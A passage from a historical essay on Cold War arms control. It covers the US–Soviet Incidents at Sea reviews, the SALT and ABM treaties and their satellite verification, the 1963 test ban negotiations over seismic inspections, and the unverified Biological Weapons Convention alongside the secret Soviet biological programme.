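The Reagan administration scaled back the travel and sightseeing that accompanied the reviews. In 1979 the visiting Soviet officers toured New York and Newport. In 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden shop in the Virginia suburbs. In 1982 Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, barred the American delegation from taking overnight trips outside Moscow. The talks stayed cordial despite these restrictions.

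At a news conference in 1983, John Lehman, the secretary of the navy, described how complaints had led both sides to change their conduct. When a type of Soviet harassment became a pattern, the Americans raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". When the Soviets complained about the way American aircraft flew up alongside Soviet bombers approaching US exercises, the US Navy changed its procedures. Lehman's praise for the agreement is more convincing because he was an outspoken advocate of a larger navy to confront the Soviet Union. His admission that the Americans changed their conduct too is even stronger evidence, because officials rarely volunteer that the other side had a point.

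A more serious test came that September, when a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, KAL 007, west of Sakhalin. Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese vessels searching for the wreckage, and the United States protested through the channel set up in 1972. Admiral Sylvester Foley, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet, recalled telling the Soviets to "cut it out, and they did". According to Rear Admiral Ronald Kurth, the Soviet delegation at the 1984 review was very conciliatory, discussing its ships' conduct openly and trying hard to restore confidence.

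Captain Edward Melanson, who served on the American delegation, thought Soviet admirals cared so much about this modest set of rules because it gave them prestige. Their navy was the only branch of the Soviet armed forces that dealt directly with its American counterpart. Redden and Saunders add that this standing may have helped it compete for money at home. The Soviet navy therefore had its own reason to keep the agreement alive, whatever the politicians were doing. By the 1980s the reviews were the only direct contact between the two militaries, and the officers used them to raise other concerns.

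### How far did incidents fall?

Winkler writes that incidents "dropped off substantially" in the first ten years, and McKinney calls the decline in their number and severity dramatic. Lehman said in 1985 that their frequency was "way down from what it was in the 1960s and early 1970s". None of the three statements includes yearly counts, so they don't show how large the decline was. The Naval Historical Foundation's *Incidents at Sea*, a review of Winkler's book, notes that he lists over 300 reportable incidents since 1972. That is roughly seven a year up to 2016, when the book's coverage ends, and it includes encounters with the Chinese navy, with which the United States later made separate arrangements. The total shows that incidents continued, but it can't show a decline because it starts in the year of the agreement.

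The agreement was probably not the only cause of the decline. Incidents had also fallen in 1968 and 1969, without any agreement, before rising again a year later. Détente began at about the same time as the new rules and would have encouraged restraint anyway. But better relations cannot explain the fleets' conduct in the 1980s. Détente was over and changes in American strategy were bringing the two fleets into closer contact, yet the dissertation abstract describes their behaviour as correct and professional, with small exceptions. The most direct evidence that the agreement helped comes from cases such as the KAL 007 search, in which a specific practice ended soon after a complaint about it.

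### The Black Sea collisions, 1988

In 1979 President Carter began a more aggressive programme of sending warships through waters where the United States rejected another country's claims. International law lets foreign ships cross a country's coastal waters if they do nothing to threaten it, a right called innocent passage. The United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about how far this right applied to warships off the Soviet coast. In February 1988 two American warships sailed close to the Crimean Peninsula to exercise the right, and two Soviet warships rammed them.

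The 1972 rules did not cover these waters, but the two navies could still discuss the collisions at the annual review. A Soviet admiral protested that summer that the American operations were "unnecessarily provocative". Vice Admiral Henry Mustin, the American representative, agreed with him and afterwards recommended that the United States back off. In September 1989, at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, the Soviet Union acknowledged the right of innocent passage, and the United States signalled that it no longer needed to demonstrate that right in these waters. McKinney considers this exchange the most useful part of the story for policy makers today, because each side got what it cared about most without a public defeat.

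### A change in the form of the contest

Yuan Zhang, a historian at Wuhan University, used US records to argue that the agreement did not ease the tension between the two governments and "merely changed the form of confrontation". In a talk described in the Wilson Center's *Beyond Competition?*, he said each government wanted fewer incidents only in the way that best suited its strategy and tactics. Many other accounts treat the agreement as a model of how rivals can reduce a shared danger.

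The White House papers support the first part of his argument. American officials wanted to protect intelligence gathering, kept submarine encounters out of the agreement and refused to set fixed distances. Soviet officials pressed for limits on aircraft encounters, which mattered most to them because the United States had been watching their country from the air for 25 years. But governments that each seek an advantage can still share an interest in avoiding collisions.

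His second point is accurate, but it is a weak criticism. Ships kept shadowing each other and gathering intelligence after 1972, but both navies had wanted to keep doing this without killing anyone by accident. Fewer mock attacks and collisions were a real improvement for the crews.

These accounts contain little evidence from the Soviet side. McKinney points out that Winkler interviewed or corresponded with nearly every important American but used almost no Russian sources, and Zhang's argument also rests on American records. It is therefore unclear whether Soviet officers thought the Americans were usually at fault, or whether Moscow ordered some of the harassment as a signal. If it did, the Soviet Union gave up a useful way of applying pressure by signing the agreement, and worry about inexperienced captains cannot fully explain why it accepted the rules.

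## SALT, whose limits satellites could check

The crew of an American destroyer could see a Soviet mock attack, but a missile silo in Siberia was thousands of miles from any American observer. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, or SALT, dealt with the long-range missiles and bombers with which each country could destroy the other. The talks ran from 1969 to 1979 and produced two agreements in 1972 and a treaty in 1979 that never came into force. Both sides checked the 1972 agreements without entering each other's territory.

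### Why the talks began in 1969

For most of the 1960s the Soviet Union had far fewer long-range missiles than the United States, so a freeze would have kept it behind. The gap then narrowed quickly. According to the State Department's account of SALT, reprinted in Russian Life (2007), the United States had added no launchers since 1967, when it had 1,054 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) on land and 656 missiles on submarines. Soviet ICBMs rose from around 1,000 to around 1,500 during the first round of SALT alone. ChinaTalk's *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, which draws on the historian Hal Brands, dates real negotiation from the point when the Soviet Union came close to parity. The Soviet Union could now accept a limit without accepting inferiority, and the United States had a reason to want one because it had stopped adding launchers while the Soviet Union was still adding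 them.

Both governments also faced a costly race in missile defense. An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system tries to shoot down incoming warheads. If one country could weaken a retaliatory strike, its rival would probably build more missiles to get through, and both would pay for defenses and for the missiles to overcome them. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, made this argument to Premier Kosygin in 1967. Kosygin answered angrily that "defense is moral, aggression is immoral", and the Soviet Union was already building an ABM system around Moscow. Two years later Soviet leaders were willing to discuss limits. They may have accepted McNamara's argument, or they may have doubted they could win a technical race against the United States.

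Safeguard, the American system, survived in the Senate in August 1969 only because the vice president broke a tie. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), a set of American briefing notes reproduced on a private website, acknowledges that the administration could not have got the full system through Congress. The United States was therefore bargaining with a defense it would probably never have finished.

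These interests would have produced no agreement without a way to check compliance, because Moscow still refused to admit inspectors. Reconnaissance satellites had been photographing Soviet missile fields since 1960. A silo took many months to build, and the excavations, roads and fences around it were hard to hide from satellites that passed over repeatedly. In July 1969, before deciding what to propose, the Nixon administration set up a Verification Panel to work out whether it could monitor Soviet activity under an agreement. The panel had met nearly fifty times by October 1972 and became the main forum for every technical question in the talks, according to the Office of the Historian's *Preface* to the official documents on SALT.

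The talks were slow to start. President Johnson had planned to announce them in August 1968 but dropped the idea when Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia. In June 1969 William Rogers, the secretary of state, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States could begin on 30 or 31 July, according to a State Department record. The delegations first met in Helsinki on 17 November. The Arms Control Association's *Fifty Years Ago, the First Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Began* (2019) reports that Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, opened by telling the Soviet side that limits were in both countries' interest. University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control* explains that President Nixon also had the broader aim of giving Soviet leaders so large a stake in good relations that they would avoid adventures elsewhere.

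### Secrecy between and within the delegations

The Soviet delegation proposed a complete ban on press briefings in Helsinki, and the Americans agreed. Time's *Smiles and Suspicion at SALT* describes delegates clinking champagne glasses while the Americans worried about the security arrangements.

Soviet officers kept some secrets from their own civilian colleagues. *Cold Dawn and the Mind of Kissinger* (Allison, 1974) describes an early session at which Vladimir Semenov, the deputy foreign minister who led the Soviet delegation, mixed up the small American Minuteman missile and the enormous Soviet SS-9. Colonel-General Nikolai Ogarkov, the senior Soviet officer, broke in to correct him. Ogarkov then asked an American delegate to stop talking so specifically about Soviet hardware, because "such matters need not concern our civilian colleagues". Dobrynin later confirmed, at a conference whose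 transcript the National Security Archive published, that the Foreign Ministry "really knew very little" about Soviet military thinking. He said he had never heard what the country's military doctrine was, beyond the claim that it was defensive. CNA (2024), an American research organization, finds that the Russian military's influence on arms control policy still depends partly on whether it can monopolize the relevant information.

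The American side also kept information from its own negotiators. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, negotiated secretly with Dobrynin in Washington while the official delegations met in Helsinki and Vienna. Raymond Garthoff, a member of the American delegation, said in an interview published by the National Security Archive that most of the delegation learned of this only in May 1971, after nearly a year. The Office of the Historian describes the messages between Smith and Kissinger as often "a dialogue of miscommunication, if not outright misunderstanding".

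Yuriy Lebedev, a Soviet military expert at the talks, remembered them more warmly. The summary of his 1986 interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* reports a positive atmosphere and basic trust between the sides. He may be right that the talks were cordial, but the Soviet delegation never supplied an official count of its own missiles during the first round, so the two sides bargained over American estimates of Soviet forces. Washington could tolerate this because it had photographs and didn't need to take Moscow's word for the numbers.

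### The ABM Treaty and the Interim Agreement

Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet party leader, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972, the day after the Incidents at Sea Agreement. The ABM Treaty limited missile defenses and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze offensive missile launchers for five years, to give the two governments time to negotiate a more complete agreement. A launcher meant a silo in the ground or a tube in a submarine, regardless of which missile it held.

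| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| ABM sites | 2, cut to 1 in 1974 | 2, cut to 1 in 1974 |
| Interceptors at each site | 100 | 100 |
| ICBM launchers on land | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile launchers on submarines | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines | 44 | 62 |
| Bombers | No limit | No limit |
| Warheads on each missile | No limit | No limit |

The submarine limits were higher than what either side then had, and a country could reach them only by retiring older launchers. In total, the agreement allowed the Soviet Union 2,568 launchers and the United States 1,764. American officials accepted this because the United States had many more bombers and warheads. Senator Henry Jackson objected, and Congress adopted his demand that any future treaty give the United States equal numbers.

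The rules for missile defense aimed to stop either country from protecting its whole territory. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017), the two permitted sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not form a regional defense. Any new radar for early warning of a missile attack had to stand on the country's border and face outward, because a large radar deep inside the country could also guide interceptors over a wide area. Such radars take years to build, whereas a government might build interceptors quickly and in secret, so limiting the radars gave the other side several years' warning.

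By signing, each government agreed to leave nearly all its cities open to the other's missiles. Neither was relying on the other's good intentions, because each kept enough missiles to retaliate and neither could have built a shield that worked.

### Rules that protected the satellites

Both agreements include the same three undertakings on checking compliance. In the text of *SALT I* (1972) they make up Article V:

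1. Each side would use its own national technical means, in a manner consistent with international law.
2. Neither side would interfere with the other's national technical means.
3. Neither side would use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification.

The second rule barred each country from shooting down, blinding or jamming the satellites watching it. Twelve years earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a U-2 for taking the same kind of photograph. The third rule banned concealment such as camouflage nets over a missile field, but neither side had to change its existing construction practices, so a shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could continue to do so.

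By accepting satellite monitoring, the Soviet Union gave up less than it had refused to give up in 1955. American satellites were already passing overhead, and stopping them would have been difficult and would have invited retaliation. Moscow accepted exposure it could not avoid, in return for the same protection for its own satellites, which were photographing the United States. Neither text defines "national technical means". The vague wording suited both governments, which treated their satellites as secret. No American president publicly acknowledged photographing other countries from space until 1978.

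According to the official summary in Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, American officials had intensively researched how to check an agreement without access to Soviet territory. They had given up Eisenhower's demand for complete inspection and instead set limits on things their sensors could count.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

A photograph can show that something has changed but not why. The two governments created the Standing Consultative Commission to deal with such questions, and each appointed a commissioner, a deputy and a small staff. The commission met in Geneva and had no power to punish anyone. Its proceedings were confidential, which let officials explain themselves without admitting fault in public. The American minutes of a June 1974 meeting at the Soviet mission, which the CIA released in 2003 as *US/USSR Standing Consultative Commission*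 (1974), were originally classified secret.

A suspected violation had to go through several American committees before the US commissioner could raise it. *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification*, a critical 1978 Heritage Foundation paper, describes one group of intelligence officials who reviewed the evidence and another group, under the National Security Council, that prepared material for the commission.

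In 1973 American analysts noticed new silos of an unfamiliar design at Soviet missile bases. If the silos were for missiles, they broke the freeze. The Soviet commissioner replied that they were launch-control centres, and the Americans accepted this after several years of watching. In 1973 and 1974 a Soviet air-defense radar appeared to be tracking ballistic missiles in flight, which the ABM Treaty forbade. The activity stopped shortly after the United States complained. The Soviet Union also made complaints. One was that the shelters American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction work hid the silos from Soviet satellites. The United States eventually made the shelters smaller.

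In a history reprinted by Russian Life (2008), the State Department wrote that in every case it had raised, the Soviet activity "has either ceased or additional information has allayed U.S. concern". That judgment came from a department that had negotiated the agreements and wanted another. In September 1979, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee questioned the current and former American commissioners and two senior intelligence officials about the matter in closed session.

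Critics pointed to the SS-19, a Soviet missile much larger than the one it replaced. The Interim Agreement barred both sides from converting launchers for light missiles into launchers for heavy ones, but the Soviet delegation had refused to define "heavy". American negotiators pressed the point until the last week. On 23 May 1972 Brezhnev told them "very irritably" that "you cannot put large missiles into small holes", according to the official record quoted in *SALT and the Classic Era of Arms Control* (Aftergood, 2010). Soviet engineers soon fitted the SS-19 into modified versions of the older missile's silos. *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, a hostile assessment preserved in the CIA's files, criticizes the United States for waiting until 1975 to question the missile and then accepting the Soviet answer at once.

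The complaint about American timidity is fair, but the satellites and the commission had both worked. The United States knew the missile's size, but it had only a unilateral statement of what counted as heavy, so it could not show that the Soviet Union had broken a rule both sides had accepted.

### Launchers limited, warheads left free

By 1969 engineers had found a way to put several warheads on one missile and send each to a different target, using multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs). A satellite could photograph a silo, but as Time explained that November, the photograph could not show how many warheads the missile inside was carrying. The Interim Agreement limited only launchers, which were easy to count.

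The difficulty of monitoring was only part of the reason SALT did not ban MIRVs. In 1970 the United States proposed a ban on testing and deploying them, with on-site inspection that it knew Moscow would reject. The Soviet Union proposed a ban on production and deployment that still allowed testing, which would have let it catch up. Nobody could have checked the production ban from outside. A ban on flight tests alone might have worked, because radars and listening posts could observe a missile releasing several warheads, and no general would rely on an untested weapon. But the United States had been testing MIRVs since 1968, began to deploy them in June 1970, and did not want to stop. According to the briefing notes of May 1972, the agreement "interrupts the momentum of Soviet programs" while leaving American work on MIRVs alone.

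The warhead totals grew fast as a result. Pentagon estimates from the time, rounded, give the following numbers for missiles and bombers together.

| Year | American strategic warheads | Soviet strategic warheads |
|---|---|---|
| 1972 | 5,700 | 2,500 |
| 1979 | 9,200 | 5,000 |

The two countries added about 6,000 warheads in seven years without breaking the freeze. The cap on launchers may have encouraged this, since putting more warheads on each missile was the obvious way to expand an arsenal. The American advantage didn't last, because the Soviet Union tested its first MIRVs in 1973 and its larger missiles could carry more of them. American planners came to fear that a fraction of the Soviet force could destroy most of their silos. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder in 1969 and 1970 about a world with MIRVs.

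### SALT II and its counting rules

President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on the outline of a second treaty at Vladivostok in November 1974. Each side would be allowed 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers, of which 1,320 could carry MIRVs. Filling in the details took almost five years. According to a history of the talks reproduced in The Aerospace Corporation (2021), the two main disputes were over cruise missiles, which fly low like small aircraft, and a new Soviet bomber, the Backfire. The Americans thought the Backfire might be able to reach the United States, while the Soviets insisted that it was a medium-range aircraft. The treaty left it out, and Brezhnev gave a separate assurance that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 a year.

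President Carter and Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty limited each side to 2,400 strategic launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, which would have required the Soviet Union to dismantle about 250. Within that total, each side could have at most 1,200 launchers for ballistic missiles with MIRVs, of which at most 820 could be on land.

Satellites still could not see how many warheads a missile carried, so the negotiators wrote rules that could be checked without looking inside a nose cone. American sensors could observe flight tests, so if a country had ever tested a type of missile with MIRVs, every missile of that type counted as having them. A similar rule covered launchers. At two bases in Ukraine, Derazhnya and Pervomaisk, the Soviet Union kept single-warhead and MIRVed missiles in silos that looked much alike from above. It agreed to count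 all the silos there, about 180, as MIRVed, although some held single-warhead missiles. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on each missile type, normally at the number already tested, with a maximum of ten for a new ICBM.

Bombers needed similar rules. The treaty text, reprinted by the National Academies, lists the existing types that counted, such as the American B-52 and the Soviet Tupolev-95, and adds any bomber equipped for cruise missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The Soviet Union also provided official figures for its own forces for the first time, after years of negotiating using American figures.

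Counting missiles by how they had been tested made the test data more important. A missile in a test flight radios back measurements of its speed, fuel and engine performance, known as telemetry. American stations intercepted these signals and used them to estimate how much a missile could lift and how many warheads it released. In the 1970s Soviet engineers began to encrypt some of the signals. Washington called this concealment, and Moscow replied that much of the data had nothing to do with the treaty. They compromised by banning encryption whenever it impeded verification, but they did not list which data each side needed to receive.

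The gap was hard to close, because naming the signals the United States needed would have told the Soviets which ones it could intercept. The transparency–security trade-off usually constrains the country being observed, but here it also constrained the observer. The United States also lost its listening posts in Iran, which had monitored Soviet tests from close by, when revolution overthrew the Shah in early 1979. Opponents of the treaty argued, with good reason, that its most ingenious rules depended on data that were becoming harder to get.

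In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on SALT II, which it never held. Each government nevertheless said it would not undercut the treaty as long as the other also refrained. Ronald Reagan had called SALT II "fatally flawed" as a candidate, but as president he decided in 1985 to retire a missile submarine so that a new one would not take the United States over the limit. Neither side had a legal duty to comply, but each could still count the other's launchers and could expect the other to build more if it exceeded the limits first.

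This arrangement ended in 1986. In May, Reagan announced that the United States would no longer follow the SALT limits, citing Soviet encryption and a new missile, the SS-25, which Moscow called a permitted update of an old one. In November, the US Air Force put a 131st B-52 with cruise missiles into service, which took the country past the limit of 1,320. The Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control*, a 1988 paper by advocates of a harder line, describes a long struggle in which the Pentagon and other agencies pressed to end compliance, while the State Department put more weight on relations with allies.

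### The Krasnoyarsk radar, 1983–1989

In the summer of 1983, American satellites photographed a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in central Siberia. It was hundreds of miles from the nearest border and faced north-east, across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty prohibited an early-warning radar in that place. The United States raised the matter in the Standing Consultative Commission, and the Soviet side answered that the radar was for tracking objects in space, a use the treaty allowed anywhere.

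The explanation was hard to believe, because the building closely resembled known early-warning radars and pointed at a gap in their coverage. But a photograph could not prove what an unfinished radar was for. The Soviet Union also accused the United States of breaking the treaty by modernizing its radars in Greenland and Britain. Within the Reagan administration, according to the Heritage Foundation, the State Department considered Krasnoyarsk a technical violation that called for more persuasion. Hard-liners saw it as a possible first step towards a national missile defense.

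The Soviet Union then gave way in stages. It let American congressmen tour the site in September 1987 and stopped construction a month later. At the Jackson Hole meeting of September 1989, the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar. On 23 October he told the Soviet legislature that it had been a plain violation of the treaty. Soviet participants have since explained that the military chose the site largely to save money, because building at a lawful location in the far north would have cost much more.

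Satellites detected the violation years before the radar could have worked, and the radar never became operational. The Soviet Union gained nothing from it and lost a great deal of credibility. Yet the Soviets took six years after the first photographs to admit the violation, and in that time the political situation changed much more than the evidence. Mikhail Gorbachev's government wanted a treaty cutting strategic weapons, and the United States had said it would not conclude one while the radar stood.

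### The United States leaves the ABM Treaty

The ABM Treaty stayed in force for ten years after the Soviet Union dissolved. It allowed either side to leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardized its supreme interests. President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States withdrew on 13 June 2002, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

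Bush withdrew from the treaty because he wanted missile defenses that it prohibited, to protect against a small attack by a country such as North Korea or Iran. He did not accuse Russia of cheating and no longer regarded it as an enemy. In 1972 both governments had preferred leaving their countries undefended against missiles to racing to build defenses. By 2001 the United States no longer did, and proof of Russian compliance would not have changed that. President Putin called the decision a mistake but said it did not threaten Russian security. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles.

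## The test ban and the biological weapons treaty, where checking was weak

Satellite images showed how many missile silos a country had, but not whether a tremor was an earthquake or a small underground nuclear test, or what a laboratory was working on. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain avoided the first problem by leaving underground tests out of their test ban. In 1972 they joined other countries in banning biological weapons, but the treaty included no means of checking compliance, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its programme.

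### The experts' conference, 1958

Nuclear explosions in the open air scatter radioactive dust called fallout. In 1954 fallout from an American test reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew. Physicians warned of worldwide harm, and both superpowers began to discuss a ban. According to *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996), the superpowers repeated their 1946 dispute about the order of steps, and the Soviet Union again wanted the controls to come last.

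On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series of tests nine days earlier, and the Americans were about to start one, so President Eisenhower called the offer a gimmick. He proposed that scientists first work out whether a ban could be monitored. They met in Geneva on 1 July.

The scientists soon agreed that instruments could detect explosions in the air or the sea from far away. Underground tests were much harder to detect, because a deeply buried explosion releases no debris and leaves only a tremor to measure. The scientists had data from just one such test, an American explosion equal to 1,700 tons of TNT.

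One known way to tell an explosion from an earthquake was to check which way the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so every distant seismograph should first register an upward movement. An earthquake pushes some ground outward and pulls some inward, so at least a few seismographs should first register a downward movement. But background noise often hid the first movement.

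The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 monitoring posts. Two American physicists calculated that identifying 90 percent of one-kiloton explosions would take 650 posts. The conference settled on a British compromise of about 170, which the experts expected to identify 90 percent of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of the rest, perhaps 20 a year by the Soviet estimate and 100 by the American one. The West wanted every unexplained tremor to lead to an inspection, and the Soviet Union wanted a veto over each visit.

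### Earthquakes and hidden explosions

Formal talks began on 31 October 1958, and the three governments stopped testing while they negotiated. In January 1959 the Americans reported that new tests in Nevada had made explosions look much harder to identify. They now expected the proposed network to identify explosions reliably only above about 20 kilotons. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 100 to 500 tremors a year in the Soviet Union and China would look like five-kiloton explosions.

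Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, then calculated that setting off a bomb in a large enough cavity might reduce the shaking of the ground by a factor of 300. The physicist Hans Bethe, who helped present the theory in Geneva, recalled that the Soviet delegates seemed stunned that Americans thought them capable of cheating on such a scale. They asked why a country that wanted a treaty would spend money on ways to evade it. But a government relying on a treaty needs to know how the other side could break it. The method proved difficult in practice, and by 1965 American engineers had spent more than $3.2 million on a test cavity without starting to build it.

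In April 1959 Eisenhower suggested banning only tests in the lower atmosphere and the ocean. Khrushchev refused, because the United States could have gone on testing underground and in space. In February 1960 the Americans proposed also banning underground tests above seismic magnitude 4.75, which they equated with about 20 kilotons. They asked to inspect about 30 percent of unexplained tremors, which they thought would deter cheating and mean about 20 visits a year to the Soviet Union. In March Moscow accepted the size limit but also wanted a halt to smaller tests without verification.

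The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September 1961. CNA's *Working with the Adversary* (2023) lists the problems that had troubled the talks by then: doubts about verification, domestic pressure to resume testing and competition for public opinion. An American panel concluded that Soviet scientists had done much of the preparatory research during the moratorium, when American laboratories had not even been allowed to buy cable in case it looked like a plan to resume. This gave American opponents of a ban without verification a good argument.

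### Seven inspections or three

The numbers came closer over the next two years but never met.

| Date | Western position, inspections a year in the Soviet Union | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 20 | 3 |
| November 1961 | 12 to 20 | None |
| Late 1962 | 8 to 10 | 2 or 3 |
| February 1963 | 7 | 2 or 3 |
| April 1963 | Reportedly 30 over seven years | Hints that the offer might lapse |
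| July 1963 | Willing to drop underground tests | None |

The Americans feared that a very small quota of inspections would be useless. In *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean 1963), Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, reported telling Vasily Kuznetsov, a Soviet deputy foreign minister, that three inspections would really amount to one. He said the United States could never risk using its last inspection, and that once it had used one, the two sides would argue about whether it could use the others.

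The United States also had a political reason to ask for more inspections. A treaty needed two-thirds of the Senate, and by March 1963 a complete ban looked unlikely to win enough votes even if Moscow accepted an inspection quota. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Kennedy administration officials disagreed about how many inspections were necessary.

By 1962 better data suggested that the Soviet Union had only 10 to 15 unexplained tremors a year above the 1960 size limit. Thirty percent of those is three or four, close to what Khrushchev was offering. But the Americans had since dropped the size limit, and a ban on every test would have left many smaller tremors to explain.

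The Soviets feared espionage. "You cannot sneak spies into our bedroom," Khrushchev said, as quoted in TIME's *Russia*. When Moscow withdrew its offer of inspections in November 1961, it said the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*. Fear of spying doesn't explain why Moscow would tolerate two or three visits but not seven. Khrushchev may have thought he was accepting an American number, since Kuznetsov told the Geneva disarmament conference in February 1963 that Dean had offered three. Dean denied this, writing that he had spoken of a figure nearer eight to ten after Kuznetsov reminded him that he had once called the number "small". If Soviet leaders believed Kuznetsov's version, the American demand would have looked to them like a broken promise.

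A last compromise, described in the April 1963 press report *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (Papers Past), would have spread about 30 inspections over seven years, but it also failed.

### The treaty of 1963

On 2 July 1963 Khrushchev announced that he would accept a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. For the first time, he did not also ask for a halt to underground tests. The West had offered such a treaty the previous August, and the Cuban missile crisis had since made the American and Soviet governments readier to compromise.

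Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow, where Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. In Harriman's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*, Khrushchev compares the inspectors to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman suggested keeping someone in the room to watch the cat, but Khrushchev replied that it would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head. The negotiators stopped arguing about inspection and agreed on a text by 25 July, and the foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

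The test ban treaty contains no verification system. The JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* explains that leaving out underground tests removed the need for inspectors. Each country could watch for the remaining tests with its own instruments. Underground explosions were legal as long as no radioactive debris left the country that set them off, and its neighbours could look for such debris in their own air. ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016) notes that Western governments had long feared that a weakly controlled agreement would set a bad precedent. They avoided this by leaving underground tests, which they could not verify, out of the ban.

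None of the three countries tested in the open air again, and fallout dropped sharply. But the treaty did little to slow weapons development. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff made a large underground programme a condition of their support, and over the next three decades six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests.

Those tests also showed that the experts had been too pessimistic. An explosion and an earthquake may send equally strong waves through the deep earth, but the earthquake usually sends much stronger waves along the surface, so comparing the two kinds of wave is a good way to tell the events apart. Seismologists were still working this out in 1963, too late to help the negotiators. Richards and Zavales conclude that by the late 1960s monitoring had reached the standard the United States had wanted in 1963. Romney had testified that 100 to 500 tremors would be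 ambiguous, but the number turned out to be roughly zero.

The Soviet claim that inspectors were unnecessary was therefore closer to the truth than the American estimates, although Kuznetsov had refused to offer scientific evidence for it. Better seismology might still not have produced a complete ban. The weapons laboratories wanted to keep testing, and a panel under Paul Nitze, a senior Pentagon official, warned that the Soviet Union could still learn most of what it needed to know from explosions too small to detect.

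### A ban without inspectors, 1972

The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had banned the use of biological weapons but not their possession. In July 1969 Britain proposed a treaty to abolish the weapons. That November President Nixon announced that the United States was giving up its own, and by mid-1971 it had destroyed its stocks. The Soviet Union opposed a separate biological treaty until 1971. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, American and Soviet negotiators then removed the verification measures and a ban on research from the British draft.

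Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it entered into force in 1975. It forbids developing, producing or stockpiling the weapons. A state that suspects a violation can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The United States could accept a biological weapons treaty without inspections because it had already given up the weapons, so the treaty mainly restricted other countries. It could also still deter a biological attack with nuclear weapons. Demanding inspectors would probably have meant no treaty, since Moscow was refusing them in every other negotiation. Inspection would also have been hard, because a laboratory that makes vaccines can look much like one that makes weapons.

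### The secret Soviet programme

When the Soviet government ratified the biological weapons treaty, it declared that it had no such weapons. But it had run a biological weapons programme since 1928 and was expanding it. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, an organization of supposedly civilian institutes that did weapons research.

CISSM traces the expansion of the Soviet programme to a 1971 memorandum in which four leading scientists promised the Communist Party's Central Committee military advances from the new genetics. The scientists mainly wanted money for their field. The military and its suppliers also saw the end of the American programme as a chance to gain an advantage. Secrecy was strict even inside the institutes, and at one only 30 of 4,200 employees were cleared to know its real purpose. *Pravda* reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the articles listing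 what it banned.

Scientists at the military institutes did know about the treaty. Their superiors told them that the United States was breaking it too and that their job was to defend the motherland. The KGB made the same claim about the United States to Biopreparat staff but never showed them evidence.

American intelligence had encouraged this suspicion. From about 1965 the United States used double agents to mislead Moscow about its biological research, and after Nixon's announcement the agents also claimed that a secret weapons programme continued. The deception ended in mid-1971, after someone alerted the National Security Council. CISSM calls the deception "inconceivably stupid" but finds no trace of it in the available Politburo papers or in accounts of the 1971 decision. It may not have affected that decision, but it was reckless, because Moscow had no way to check the claim.

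### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The Carter and Reagan administrations protested six or seven times, and the Soviet foreign ministry answered that their questions were harming the treaty and détente. Western governments were deeply suspicious, but the treaty gave them no right to visit the plant.

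The prospect of inspectors affected the Politburo more than these protests did. In November 1986 it discussed destroying its biological stocks, because a planned treaty on chemical weapons might let foreigners into Soviet plants. It set an 18-month deadline, but the military and Biopreparat kept extending it, and the research went on.

In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. His evidence persuaded American and British leaders to confront Mikhail Gorbachev. Kanatjan Alibekov, a Biopreparat official, brought a draft reply to the foreign ministry, where deputy minister Victor Karpov told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

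Gorbachev first said he would find out, then denied that the Soviet Union had biological weapons and told President Bush he had heard that the Americans had some. A Soviet official had assured him of this. The United States was telling the truth about its programme, but could not easily prove it without inspections.

### The mutual visits, 1991–1994

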